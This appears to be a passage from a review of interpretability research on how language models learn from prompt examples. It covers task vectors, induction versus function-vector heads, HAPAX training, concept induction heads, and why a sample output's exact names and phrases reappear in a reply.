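The fading also depends on the prompt having no examples. In these tests, the model had only the injected vector and the text it had written since. When the prompt includes a sample output, the model's attention heads can attend to it again at every new token and rebuild a representation that has faded.

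### Attempts to steer longer text

Todd and colleagues also ran some preliminary tests on outputs longer than a single answer. They added the French translation vector at the end of the prompt "The word 'link' can be understood as a synonym for", and again at every token that GPT-J generated. The model gave the French word "lien" and continued in French. This shows that adding the vector repeatedly can change a whole sentence, but not that the effect of adding it once would last that long.

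Yang and colleagues searched for the best possible vector instead of using the one a model forms by itself. They added a vector at one layer and adjusted it by gradient descent to maximise the probability of the correct answers. With Llama-3.1-8B and injection at the middle layer, these learned task vectors averaged 83.5% accuracy on seven short tasks. Task vectors in the style of Hendel and colleagues reached 37.8%, function vectors 37.3%, and ordinary prompting with eight examples slightly under 80%.

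They also tested a task with answers of many tokens. Each question offered a choice between an immediate benefit and a larger, later one, and they tried to make the model favour the short-sighted option. Another language model rated the answers on a ten-point scale, and answers produced with the learned vector scored higher than those produced by prompting with examples. A single vector can therefore set the general direction of an answer longer than one word. This vector was trained on correct answers, so it is uncertain whether a sample output ever creates one like it. Direction is only one feature of a text, and the ratings did not measure order or length.

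Learned vectors also worked on only a narrow range of tasks. A vector trained on judging whether one sentence follows from another scored 46% on a second dataset with the same two labels, "true" and "false", and at most 1.3% on five tasks with other labels.

*Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (Kwon, Choi and Sohn, 2026) tests generated text more broadly. The method compares the model's final-layer state with and without examples, then fits a linear map W that predicts the difference between the two, given the state without examples. For a new question with state h, it adds Wh, so the correction depends on the question. This averaged 75% on eight classification tasks with Llama-3.1-8B. A single fixed vector at the same layer reached 56%, below the 63% the model reached with neither examples nor an added vector.

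For longer outputs, they varied whether they fitted the map to the first output position or to all positions, and whether they applied it once or before every token. The translation and summary scores measure overlap with reference texts. The mathematics examples included worked reasoning.

| Map fitted to | Map applied to | Translation (BLEU) | Summaries (ROUGE-1) | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
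| No map, no examples | – | 28.4 | 22.9 | 22.3% |
| First position | First position | 30.5 | 26.0 | 20.4% |
| All positions | First position | 30.1 | 25.8 | 20.4% |
| All positions | All positions | 29.9 | 25.9 | 28.6% |
| First position | All positions | 17.2 | 21.0 | 1.6% |
| No map, examples in the prompt | – | 35.7 | 36.1 | 49.7% |

None of the four variants matched ordinary prompting with examples, and even the best variant for each task recovered only 23 to 29% of the improvement from the examples. Fitting the map to the first position and applying it everywhere gave the worst results, which suggests that the correction a model needs at the start of an answer is wrong for the middle. Mathematics scores improved only when the map covered all positions, as expected if a worked solution needs guidance at many steps.

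The comparison puts task vectors at a disadvantage because Kwon and colleagues intervene after the last layer, where a correction can change only the choice of the current token. When they apply it only once, at the first token, it can influence the rest of the text only through that token. A vector added in a middle layer also changes activations that later positions can attend to, so it might do better, but the study did not test this on generated text.

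### A whole email or report

These results make it plausible that a task-level representation shapes individual choices in a reply such as the one to Daniel. After "on Friday.", the model has to start the sign-off or write another sentence, and activity that encodes "close the email now" could determine which it does, as the colon's activity determines which task comes next. The experiments with commas suggest that the model might form a separate representation for the greeting, the thanks, the news about the charger and the sign-off shortly before writing each one. No one has yet shown this for emails, whose parts are less clearly separated than the words in a three-word list and depend more on each other.

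There is little evidence that one vector, formed before the first word, governs everything that follows. The most durable signal in the Gemma models was task identity. This signal could in principle keep a long report in the right genre or tone, but so far researchers have only read it with probes, and most of the activity that contained it did not make a model perform the task. A more direct test would be to replace a model's activity at the end of a paragraph, halfway through a long report, with activity from a run on a different sample, and count how many of the following paragraphs change.

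## Does learning from examples depend on copying or on task representations?

When a prompt contains examples, both induction heads and function-vector heads are active. Researchers have tested which of them a model relies on to learn the task by disabling heads in trained models and by training a model in a way that did little to reward copying.

How much a model relies on copying or on task representations depends heavily on the kind of task. Copying contributes a great deal in extractive tasks, where the prompt contains the answer, as when the model has to pick the first of three listed words. Function-vector heads matter most on the mainly abstractive tasks that researchers have tested. In an abstractive task, the model has to produce an answer that isn't in the prompt, such as the capital of a country.

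### The case for induction heads

In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova (2024) disabled the 1% or 3% of attention heads with the highest induction scores in Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. As a control, they disabled the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers.

Some of their tasks had arbitrary rules that a model could hardly have met in training. In one, a line of four letters had the label "Foo" if it repeated a pair, as in "X H X H", and "Bar" if the letters were random. In another, "Foo" marked a fruit followed by an animal, and "Bar" marked a piece of furniture followed by a profession. If the question was "mango shark", no example began with "mango" and an animal, so a head could not find the answer by matching the word "mango" alone. Without examples, the models scored about 50%, which is chance.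 With ten examples, the accuracies were:

| Model and task | Intact | 1% induction heads removed | 1% random heads removed | 3% induction heads removed | 3% random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, letters | 91.3% | 59.7% | 85.9% | 51.5% | 79.7% |
| Llama, word pairs | 99.4% | 96.2% | 99.3% | 69.4% | 98.3% |
| InternLM2, letters | 88.1% | 73.4% | 86.9% | 72.5% | 84.1% |

One per cent of Llama's heads is only about ten heads. To find out whether the matching itself mattered, Crosbie and Shutova left the heads in place and blocked only their attention to tokens that had followed similar tokens earlier in the prompt. When they did this to 3% of the heads, accuracy on the letter task fell to 58.7% in Llama and 61.2% in InternLM2. In InternLM2, this lowered accuracy more than removing the heads did.

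Induction heads also mattered for ordinary classification. Crosbie and Shutova measured the benefit of examples as accuracy with ten examples minus accuracy with none. When the task was to decide whether a sentence is subjective, removing the 1% of Llama's heads with the highest induction scores reduced this benefit by 64%, while removing random heads reduced it by 12%. When the task was to judge the sentiment of film reviews, removing the high-scoring heads reduced the benefit by 113%, so the model did worse with examples than without.

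In all these tasks, the right answer is one of a few labels in the examples, so a copying head has something useful to copy. Crosbie and Shutova also point out that disabling one mechanism cannot show whether others contribute. They did not check whether the heads they removed were also function-vector heads.

### Separating the two kinds of head

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) made that check in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. The models were seven from the Pythia family, four versions of GPT-2, and Llama 2. They gave every head an induction score and a function-vector score. The function-vector score is the gain in the right answer's probability, which Todd and colleagues had used to rank heads. Yin and Steinhardt treated the top 2% of heads by induction score as induction heads and the top 2% by function-vector score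 as function-vector heads.

Induction heads and function-vector heads did not overlap at all in seven of the models, and overlapped by 5 to 15% in the other five. But the two scores were correlated. In most models, a typical function-vector head had a higher induction score than 90 to 95% of all heads, and a typical induction head ranked about as high on the function-vector score. Removing the heads with the highest induction scores therefore risks removing some that also carry task information.

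To handle this overlap, Yin and Steinhardt ablated the heads with the highest induction scores that were not among the top 2% for function vectors, and they applied the reverse rule when ablating function-vector heads. In Pythia 6.9B, which has 1,024 heads, ablating 5% as induction heads disables about 51 and leaves the top 20 or so function-vector heads intact.

They then measured accuracy on 19 tasks that they had not used to select the function-vector heads, with ten examples in each prompt. When they spared no heads, removing induction heads hurt accuracy more than removing random heads did, as Crosbie and Shutova had found, but removing function-vector heads hurt it even more. When they spared the function-vector heads, removing induction heads from models above 1 billion parameters did about as much harm as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while sparing induction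 heads still cut accuracy substantially. The two kinds of head had similar effects in the smallest model, and the gap between them grew with model size.

These results are good evidence that large models can learn from examples without heads that only copy. They are weaker evidence about heads with high scores on both measures, because ablating such a head removes everything it does. Crosbie and Shutova's blocking experiment does not separate copying from task representation either. Function-vector heads also attend to the answers in the examples, so blocking that attention could remove the information they need to represent the task.

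The selection method also favors function-vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt chose these heads for their effect on correct answers but chose induction heads for where they attend in random text, so the importance of function-vector heads for accuracy is less surprising. Testing on new tasks reduces this advantage but doesn't remove it.

Some function-vector heads seem to start out as induction heads. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many heads with high function-vector scores at the end of training had high induction scores early on, which then declined. Yin and Steinhardt found no head that changed in the other direction. They conjecture that learning to copy helps the model develop the more complex function-vector mechanism. These heads might instead keep doing both jobs, with their induction scores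 falling because their attention becomes more varied. Yin and Steinhardt consider this less likely because function-vector heads without high induction scores also matter for accuracy.

### Why an older measure pointed the other way

Olsson and colleagues based their argument on how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Yin and Steinhardt call this the token-loss difference, to distinguish it from success at a task. A mechanism that predicts repeated names and phrases increases this difference even if it doesn't help the model translate a word or name a capital.

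Yin and Steinhardt measured both the token-loss difference, using 10,000 texts, and task accuracy after the same ablations. In models above 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected the token-loss difference more than removing function-vector heads did, although the gap narrowed as models grew. Removing function-vector heads had the larger effect on task accuracy. Olsson and colleagues had therefore found a real effect of induction heads on predicting running text, but it was poor evidence about learning a task from examples.

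### Knowing the allowed answers and choosing the right one

*Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (Yang, Cho and Inoue, 2025) separately measures two abilities that accuracy combines. Task recognition is knowing which answers the examples allow, such as "positive" and "negative". Task learning is working out which of those answers fits the new input. A model that answers "negative" to a favourable film review has recognised the task but not learned it, while a model that answers "the" has not recognised the task.

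They scored each head by what its output does to the labels. The recognition score is the length of the part of the output that lies in the space spanned by the labels' output vectors. The learning score is

average of a · (w(right) − w(wrong)) over the wrong labels, divided by the recognition score,

where a is the head's output and w is a label's output vector. Suppose there are two labels whose output vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular. A head that adds 2 to both logits has a recognition score of √8, or about 2.8, and a learning score of 0. A head that adds 1 to the right label and subtracts 1 from the wrong one has a recognition score of about 1.4 and a learning score of 2/1.4, also about 1.4.

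The main experiments used Llama-3-8B, seven classification datasets and eight examples per prompt. Removing the top 3% of recognition heads cut the share of answers within the allowed set from nearly 100% to about 20%. Accuracy also fell sharply, since an answer outside the set is always wrong. Removing the top 3% of learning heads lowered accuracy by about 30%, but lowered the share of answers within the set by only about 10%.

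Removing induction heads had much the same effect as removing recognition heads. The rankings are consistent with this, since the top 10% of induction heads corresponded to roughly the top 20% of heads for recognition but only the top 50% for learning. Yang and colleagues conclude that induction heads mostly help the model recognise the set of allowed answers. Copying is well suited to this because a head that attends to all the earlier labels raises all their logits, whether or not a given label fits the new input.

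They also scrambled the letters of each example text, so that "I like it" became "tkl iieI" and the examples no longer showed which text went with which label. Removing learning heads then made little difference, while removing recognition heads still severely hurt performance.

When Yang and colleagues kept the texts but replaced the labels with arbitrary ones such as "0" and "1", removing the recognition heads had little effect. They attribute this to the change in the label set, which those heads no longer recognised. Pure copying does not easily explain the result, because a pure copying head would promote "0" as readily as "negative". At least some recognition heads therefore seem to depend on what the labels mean.

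### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of tasks. Crosbie and Shutova used tasks with a few fixed labels that recur in the examples, as did Yang and colleagues. Yin and Steinhardt classify 32 of their 45 tasks as abstractive, and for most of these, such as translation, the answer is unlikely to appear in the prompt. But their abstractive group also includes sentiment and news topic classification, where the right label usually appears in at least one example, so even their average may include some correct answers produced by copying.

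The controls also differ. Crosbie and Shutova chose random heads from the same layers, which rules out the possibility that those layers are simply more important. The removed heads could still have mattered for a reason other than copying, which Yin and Steinhardt's exclusions address. But Yin and Steinhardt's result may not carry over to InternLM2-20B, because they tested older and mostly smaller models and the function-vector scores in Llama 2 were low.

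A difference in scoring makes the results harder to reconcile. Crosbie and Shutova took the allowed label with the highest probability as the model's answer, so a model could not lose points by answering outside the set. When Llama fell from 91% to 52% on the letter task, it must have lost the ability to choose between "Foo" and "Bar", which Yang and colleagues would call task learning. Induction heads, or heads that also do induction, therefore did more on this task than supply the allowed answers.

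The meaning of the labels may explain the difference. A model that has identified the possible labels as "positive" and "negative" can classify a film review using what it learned in training. But nothing in its training connects "X H X H" with "Foo", so it has to compare the new line with the examples and take the label from those that resemble it. This is a looser form of the matching that induction heads do on repeated text.

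### Training a model with little reason to copy

Ablation shows what a trained model depends on, but not whether it could have learned the tasks without copying. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Sahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2026) changes the training instead. Its method is called HAPAX, after the linguistic term for a word that occurs only once in a text.

Normal training adjusts a model's weights to improve its prediction of every token. HAPAX leaves out tokens that an induction head could predict. The token at position j doesn't count if it and the token before it form a pair that occurred earlier in the same context:

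(x(j−1), x(j)) = (x(i−1), x(i)) for some earlier position i.

The model still reads these tokens but gains nothing from predicting them. If "All the best, Oren Tully" occurs twice in a text, the second "All" counts as long as the token before it is different, but the rest of the second sign-off doesn't.

Sahin and colleagues trained a normal model and a HAPAX model, each with 1 billion parameters, on the same 41.7 billion tokens. The HAPAX rule excluded 31.7% of the tokens. By the end of training, the HAPAX model's accuracy at continuing repeated random sequences was 66% lower than the normal model's. Only one of the HAPAX model's 128 heads ever had an induction score above 0.8, compared with 12 in the normal model.

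Excluding nearly a third of the tokens might have weakened the HAPAX model in general, so the researchers trained a control model that excluded the same number of tokens at random positions. After 5,000 steps, accuracy on repeated sequences was 93.5% for the control model, 93.7% for the normal model, and 13.3% for the HAPAX model. The HAPAX model therefore copied poorly because of which tokens were excluded, not how many.

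The HAPAX model did much worse than the normal model on extractive tasks. When the task was to pick the first of three words, the normal model's accuracy was 95% and the HAPAX model's was 19%. But on 34 abstractive tasks with five examples each, their average accuracy was nearly equal, at 20.6% for the normal model and 19.5% for the HAPAX model. The difference was statistically significant on 22 of these tasks, and the HAPAX model did better on 13 of those 22.

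Even this comparison favoured the normal model, because some abstractive tasks have few possible answers. One task, which asks for the instrument a musician plays, has only four, so the right one often appears among the examples by chance. Sahin and colleagues therefore repeated the tests with examples that never had the same answer as the question:

| Task | Normal, ordinary examples | HAPAX, ordinary examples | Normal, answer excluded | HAPAX, answer excluded |
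|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 34 tasks | 20.6% | 19.5% | 15.1% | 22.1% |
| Sentiment | 64.6% | 17.4% | 2.7% | 36.8% |
| Country to capital | 29.6% | 42.3% | 30.7% | 42.3% |
| Present to past tense | 55.3% | 78.2% | 55.3% | 78.2% |

When the examples excluded the answer, the HAPAX model beat the normal model on 26 of the 28 tasks where their scores differed significantly. The normal model's average score fell by more than a quarter, so copying had inflated its ordinary score. A test of "abstractive" learning can therefore reward copying unless researchers control which answers appear in the examples.

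Excluding the correct answer from the examples biases the test against copying when a task has only two labels. All five examples then carry the wrong label, and a model that tends to copy will repeat it. This is probably why the normal model scored 2.7% on sentiment, far below the 50% expected from random guessing. The capitals and past-tense tasks are more informative because excluding the answer changed little or nothing there, and the HAPAX model still did better than the normal one.

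Larger models gave similar results. With 2.8 billion parameters, the normal model averaged 23.0% on ordinary examples and the HAPAX model averaged 25.2%. With the answer excluded, the normal model averaged 18.4% and the HAPAX model 30.3%. Function-vector heads also developed in the HAPAX model, and removing them lowered its accuracy on abstractive tasks.

These findings count against a strong version of Yin and Steinhardt's conjecture, that a model must first become good at copying. They leave room for a weaker version, because HAPAX reduced copying but didn't eliminate it. Sahin and colleagues also trained a stricter variant that excluded tokens similar to an earlier match as well, which cut repetition accuracy by 89%. This variant averaged only 10.9% on abstractive tasks, or 12.8% with the answer excluded. But it excluded 52.5% of all tokens, so the model may have scored low because it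 lost too much useful training.

A model that can learn tasks without much copying may still come to depend on parts of the copying circuit when trained normally. Removing the two strongest previous-token heads brought the normal model's accuracy close to zero but did less damage to the HAPAX model. Previous-token heads have uses besides copying, such as joining fragments into words, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of copying.

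The experiment also helps explain the token-loss difference. In two further runs, this difference rose abruptly in the normal models, peaking at 0.45 at step 1,600. In the HAPAX models, it stayed near zero until step 1,800 and then became negative. Yet with the answer excluded, both kinds of model started to improve on abstractive tasks at about the same time, after step 3,000. In the main run, Sahin and colleagues also calculated the difference using only positions that copying could not predict. The normal model's sudden rise disappeared, and its results no longer differed reliably from the HAPAX model's.

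### From one-word answers to a sample output

Most of these tests use five or more examples, whereas a sample output is usually the only one in the prompt. The number of examples can change how important a kind of head appears. On Crosbie and Shutova's letter task, removing 1% of heads lowered Llama's accuracy from 67% to 62% with five examples, but from 91% to 60% with ten. With five examples, the intact model had learned less of the rule, so removing heads could undo less learning. These results don't show how much removing heads would impair a model that had read a single long sample.

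Imitating a sample output also usually does not involve choosing from a fixed list of answers. Yang and colleagues note that recognising the allowed labels limits accuracy in classification but not in open-ended writing, and when they steered generated reviews, learning heads were more useful than recognition heads. Many different replies to Daniel could follow the support worker's sample well. Parts of the reply, such as the choice of a first name after "Hi", resemble the word tasks, but an experiment that scores one short answer cannot measure whether the whole reply has the sample's length or order.

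For exact repetition, the token-loss difference is more relevant than accuracy on word tasks because it covers names and phrases that recur in natural text. Induction heads matter more for this measure, which supports the view that a sign-off such as "Oren Tully" is copied. Sahin and colleagues also had their models continue 20-token openings for up to 128 tokens. Another language model rated 84% of the normal model's continuations as not fluent, and in the examples they examined, the normal model soon began repeating itself. The HAPAX model's continuations received better ratings. Copying can therefore shape a whole passage, at least in a small model that repeats its own words.

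Of these tests, the prompts that exclude the right answer are the most similar to a single sample output. Every label in those prompts was wrong for the question, just as "Marisa", "Tuesday" and "refund" in the sample are wrong for the reply to Daniel. The normal model scored 2.7% on sentiment with these prompts, which shows what can happen when a model copies a word from the prompt where it needs a different one.

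## Why do exact names and phrases from a sample reappear?

In the customer service example, the reply ends "All the best, Oren Tully", just as the sample does. An induction circuit can produce this ending token by token, but to get from the comma to "Oren", it has to match "best" as well as the comma. The sample and the reply contain three earlier commas. "Thanks" follows two of them ("Hi Marisa," and "Hi Daniel,") and "Oren" follows one, so a head that matched the comma alone would favour "Thanks" by two to one.

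Many attention heads give more weight to longer matches. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (Oskin, 2026) examined all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B on passages from novels. In 107 heads, a one-token match attracted a disproportionate share of attention, and in 101 of those the effect grew at least 1.5-fold as the match got longer. The heads that best predicted the next word by copying selected the earlier occurrence with the longest identical preceding text only about half the time, so literal wording was not the only cue.

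Other studies also find that the words around a name affect whether a model copies it. *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (2026) reports that a model's late attention layers can copy a name without help from earlier layers, but only if they attend to the name's context. *France or Spain or Germany or France* (2026) examined induction heads in Llama-2-7b on sentences that repeat the names of countries. The heads attended to the repeated name selectively, and most strongly when the earlier and later lists had the same wording.

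Shared wording matters more when the sample is far away. In Oskin's tests, models given a description of a nearby passage found it 95% of the time. When the passage was 32,000 or 128,000 tokens back, they succeeded at most 16% of the time, including a model with 70 billion parameters. They could still find distant passages that shared a word with the question. If a worker pastes a sample at the top of a very long prompt, the word "best" in the reply may therefore lead the model back to "Oren Tully".

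### Copying a token and copying a word

*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) describes concept induction heads, which carry over the meaning of a whole word or name, alongside the induction heads that copy single tokens. The idea comes from the psychology of reading, in which people can either sound a word out or recognise it as a unit. One patient with a brain injury read "canary" as "parrot", preserving part of the meaning but not the spelling.

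To find concept induction heads, the researchers looked for heads that help with a token two steps ahead:

1. They wrote a run of random tokens followed by a word such as "waxwing", which the model splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". After a line break, they repeated the random tokens and added "w".
2. They made a second prompt in which other random tokens replaced everything before the line break, so that "waxwing" no longer appeared.
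3. They saved a head's output at the last random token before the final "w" in the first prompt, and inserted it at the same position in the second.
4. They measured how much this raised the probability of "ax".

The head's concept copying score is

average of P("ax" with the head's output inserted) − P("ax" without it),

taken over 1,024 names and other subjects from a dataset of facts. A head that carried only the next token could help the model predict "w", but "w" is already in the prompt. Raising "ax" requires information about more of the word. The token copying score comes from the same procedure, but with random tokens in place of the word, and it measures the gain for the next token instead of the one after.

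Feucht and colleagues scored every attention head in Llama-2-7b, Llama-3-8b, OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b on token copying and concept copying. The two scores were uncorrelated in Llama-3-8b and negatively correlated in the other three models, so different heads tend to do the two kinds of copying. They also tested whether concept heads just copy two tokens at a time. Some heads raised the probability of the second of two random tokens, but the largest such effect was at most a third of the largest effect for real names.

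The two kinds of head also attend to different tokens. When Llama-2-7b is about to copy "windowpane", which it splits into "window", "p" and "ane", token induction heads attend to "window", the token they are about to promote. Concept induction heads attend to "ane", where the model has processed the whole word and can represent its meaning. The division is not complete, because the head with the third-highest token copying score in Llama-2-7b also attends to "ane".

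Translation experiments show that concept induction heads carry meaning rather than spelling. Feucht and colleagues took the outputs of the top 80 concept heads while Llama-2-7b translated a word from Spanish to Italian, and inserted them while it translated another word from Japanese to Chinese. The model then tended to give the first word's meaning in Chinese. When they inserted the outputs of function-vector heads from a French–English prompt into a German–Russian one, the meaning stayed the same but the answer switched to English. The language switch did not appear for every set of languages. In both Llama models, the top concept head was also the top function-vector head.

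A follow-up, *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (2025), added up the weights of the top concept heads to extract a word's meaning from a model's internal states, and those of the top token heads to extract its written form. Arithmetic on the extracted vectors gave results that fit intuitive analogies, which suggests that the two sets of heads pick out different information about the same word.

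### Disabling each route

If there are two routes, disabling one should leave the tasks that the other can handle. Feucht and colleagues tested this with lists. The prompt contained ten words and then a parallel list, such as their English translations, that stopped before the tenth item. The model had to supply the last item. The researchers then ablated either the top token heads or the top concept heads. In Llama-2-7b, the results were:

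| Task | Token induction heads removed | Concept induction heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Copy nonsense tokens | Fails | Little effect |
| Translate, or give a synonym or antonym | Little effect | Accuracy drops |
| Copy English words | Little effect | Little effect |
| Capitalise English words | Little effect | Little effect |

Only the token route can copy nonsense, because nonsense has no meaning for a concept head to copy. A translation usually shares no tokens with the original, so the token route can't help produce it. Either route can copy an ordinary English word, so the model can still copy the word if one route stops working.

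The separation was less clear in other models. In Pythia-6.9b, removing token heads also damaged translation, synonyms and antonyms. The researchers have no good explanation, but they note that Pythia had far less training than the other models and may not have fully separated the two routes. In OLMo-2-7b, removing concept heads also reduced accuracy on nonsense. The separation was also weaker in Llama-2-7b when the researchers used only single-token words, perhaps because a token and a word are then nearly the same. Short first names are often one token, so the separation may be weaker for them too.

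Most heads have several roles. In Oskin's survey of Mistral-7B, only one of the 1,024 heads used nearly all its meaningful attention for a single kind of operation. The label "token induction head" therefore describes one of a head's roles.

Some evidence suggests a similar separation in a larger model. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) reports that removing 130 heads associated with repetition from Llama-3.1-70B reduced its accuracy on multiple-choice pattern tasks. A classifier used as a probe could still identify the pattern with 100% accuracy from the model's later concept heads, but the information it detected may not have been enough for the model to act on.

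Supplying the tenth word of a list is also easier than reproducing a passage. The model in the list test had already seen nine correct answers, and the researchers scored only the first token of the tenth. They also let four models write freely, without their top 32 token heads, after a list of English words. Llama-3-8b copied the words but dropped the numbering, Llama-2-7b put the words into sentences, and OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b copied none of them.

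Evidence from training also supports this. The HAPAX model of Şahin and colleagues still developed concept induction heads, although its training did little to encourage token copying. But it never became better at predicting a Wikipedia passage when the passage was repeated than when it first appeared. Concept heads do not seem to be enough for verbatim repetition of running text, although the training may also have taught this model to avoid repeating itself.

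### Paraphrase in place of a copy

Feucht and colleagues also tested what a model writes when the token route is damaged. They gave Llama-2-7b an ornate sentence twice, about a narrator rereading comments on a poet's lines. The intact model repeated the sentence exactly. Without its top 32 token induction heads, the model paraphrased it. It changed "comments to his lines" to "comments on his lines" and "in many cases" to "many times", dropped "not without pleasure", and moved the poet's "fiery orb" earlier in the sentence.

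They then tried a short Python loop that collects every second item from a list called "bar" in a new list called "foo". Without its top 32 token heads, Llama-3-8b wrote a list comprehension, a one-line form that does the same thing. It was the only one of the four models to write code equivalent to the original. Llama-2-7b also wrote a list comprehension, but one that did something different. These are individual examples, and the researchers chose 32 heads because that number produced paraphrase without stopping the copying altogether.

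With 32 heads removed, Llama-2-7b still wrote "a kind of opalescent light", and Llama-3-8b kept the names "foo" and "bar". Removing those heads does not remove all token copying, so the models could have reproduced these words either by copying tokens or through their meaning. The changes help distinguish the two, because Llama-2-7b kept unusual words with a clear meaning, such as "opalescent", and altered details that hardly affect the meaning, such as "to" and the order of the clauses.

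In the reply to Daniel, a model that had kept only the sample's meaning might well reuse the fairly distinctive verb "flagging". It would be less likely to match the sample's arbitrary choices, such as "thanks for flagging this" over "thank you for flagging it", or "All the best" over "Best wishes". A reply that matches many such choices in a row is good evidence of token copying. If the reply shares only the sample's meaning, concept induction or a task-level representation could explain the resemblance equally well.

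Names differ in how much they depend on the token route. A model trained on many texts about Marie Curie has a representation of her that a concept head could carry, and it can spell her name without copying it from the sample. An order code such as "RX-40917-K" has no such representation, so it depends mainly on token copying. "Oren Tully" falls between the two. Both parts look like names, which could help a concept head, but the model has no stored representation of this person from which to recover the spelling. If the token route failed, a code would probably come out wrong and an invented surname would probably shift towards a more common one, while a famous name would probably stay correct. This prediction follows from the list experiments, which did not test sign-offs.

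### Why repeated wording gets harder to avoid

A phrase becomes more likely to reappear each time it appears. In *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2023) repeated the sentence "Answer is A" in a prompt to LLaMA-7B, and the probability of "A" after "Answer is" rose from 0.03 to almost 1. Ten repetitions greatly increased a sentence's probability in models with up to 65 billion parameters, even when the sentence was made of random words.

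To find the smallest unit that has this effect, Yan and colleagues kept two tokens fixed and replaced everything else in the sentence with new random tokens each time. When the two tokens were next to each other, the probability of the second rose from about 0 to 0.4 after several repetitions. When other tokens separated them, it rose to about 0.2, however far apart they were. Keeping more tokens fixed strengthened the effect, because each one became a cue for all the later ones. Yan and colleagues call this token co-occurrence reinforcement. They also found that the more often a word has occurred in a Wikipedia passage, the more likely it is to occur again, and they suggest that models learn the reinforcement from ordinary text like this.

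Whole replies can reappear in the same way. In *Crafting a Good Prompt or Providing Exemplary Dialogues?*, Pu, Wan and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Baidu's Ernie to continue Chinese dialogues in character. In one condition, every example in the prompt contained the same conversation the model had to continue, followed by one of five human-written replies. Prompts with more than five examples therefore repeated some replies. As the number of examples rose to 11, the models' replies grew closer to the human ones until they were complete copies.

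With 11 examples, each human reply appeared only about twice on average, so the copying did not require many repetitions of any one reply. The preceding conversation, however, appeared 11 times and matched the new one exactly, which is a much closer match than the one between Marisa's refund and Daniel's charger. Pu and colleagues observed only behaviour, so their result does not show which heads did the copying. They also doubt that induction heads explain everything the models learned from examples, because Ernie's replies kept improving with more examples even when the words in those examples were in random order.

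These models are now several generations old, but newer tests still find that repetition leads to more repetition. *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026) studied two speech models that can listen and talk at the same time. The researchers inserted the word "purple", which had not come up before, into a conversation. The more often they inserted it, the more often both models repeated it over the next 20 seconds. In one model, the word that dominated a repetitive stretch had usually begun to appear more often before the stretch started.

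A model's own replies can add to the effect. Once the reply to Daniel is in the conversation, "thanks for flagging this" appears twice, so the model has two earlier uses to copy when it replies to a third customer. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) compared replies that models wrote with and without their earlier replies in the prompt. It gives examples, including some from GPT-5.2, in which mistakes and quirks of style carried over from one reply to the next. The researchers used another model to help pick these examples, so the examples show that the problem occurs in recent systems but not how common it is.

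Repetition does not always have the same cause, though. Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, gave Pythia models the openings of 16,000 ordinary sentences and always chose the most probable next token. The models ended up repeating themselves in 82% of cases. The researchers then put two copies of each repeated passage into a new prompt, which made the model continue with the same text. The outputs were identical, but the model was confident from the start of the original repetition and became confident only gradually with the new prompt.

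The heads that promoted the repetition also differed. In Pythia-1.4b, two heads promoted it in both cases. A third did so only when the prompt itself contained the repeated passage, and a fourth promoted it in the original case but suppressed it in the new one. Mahaut and Franzon estimated these contributions by translating each head's output into scores for tokens. They didn't disable any heads, so the estimates don't show whether the model needed those heads to repeat the passage. Still, a phrase that appears five times in a long report may have come from the sample only once, and the model's tendency to loop may have produced the other four.

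Yan and colleagues found the largest effects after several repetitions, so their experiments are most relevant to people who paste in several similar samples or keep a long conversation going. With a single short sample, the model is probably less likely to repeat any one phrase, unless the phrase has a long and distinctive matching context.

### Matches that the sample did not cause

An exact match can also be unrelated to the sample, as may happen with a stock phrase such as "thanks for flagging this". The name may come from elsewhere in the prompt. If the worker's request said "sign it from Oren Tully", the model would need to use that name whatever the sample contained. A copying head could still copy the tokens from the request.

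The wording can also come from training. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base answered a test question and then wrote out other questions from the same test. Of the next 15 it wrote, 14 matched the originals completely, although none was in the prompt. If a worker uses a widely published template as a sample, a model could likewise reproduce some of it from memory.

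To separate these causes, a researcher could keep the request fixed, vary only the wording in question, and generate many replies to each version. With invented numbers, the results might be:

| Version of the sample | Replies with "thanks for flagging this" | Replies signed "Oren Tully" |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 96% |
| Phrase and name deleted | 28% | 0% |
| "Appreciate the heads-up" and "Ines Marlow" instead | 9% | 0% |

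The model uses the phrase in 70% of replies when the sample contains it and in 28% when it doesn't. The sample therefore accounts for (70 − 28)/70, or 60%, of the replies that contain the phrase, assuming that the sample never stops the model from using the phrase when it otherwise would have. The sample accounts for all the replies that contain the name. If the request had named Oren Tully, the name would have appeared about equally often in all three rows.

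The last row is a poor baseline for the phrase because the model may have copied "appreciate the heads-up" instead, making the stock phrase less likely. Using 9% as the baseline would attribute too many of the matches, 87%, to the sample. The substitution is more useful for checking whether the reply follows the change. If 96% of the replies are now signed "Ines Marlow", the model is taking the name from that position in the sample. The substitution also helps distinguish copying from reciting a memorised template, because a model reciting from training would tend to keep the original wording.

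*Copying Before Suppression* (2026) tests the mechanism with a similar substitution inside the model. The researchers found heads that favoured a repeated name, then replaced the information those heads read at the name's position with information about a different name. The heads' output followed the substituted name, which is direct evidence that they copy what they read. If they simply supported whichever name was repeated, the substitution would have made no difference.

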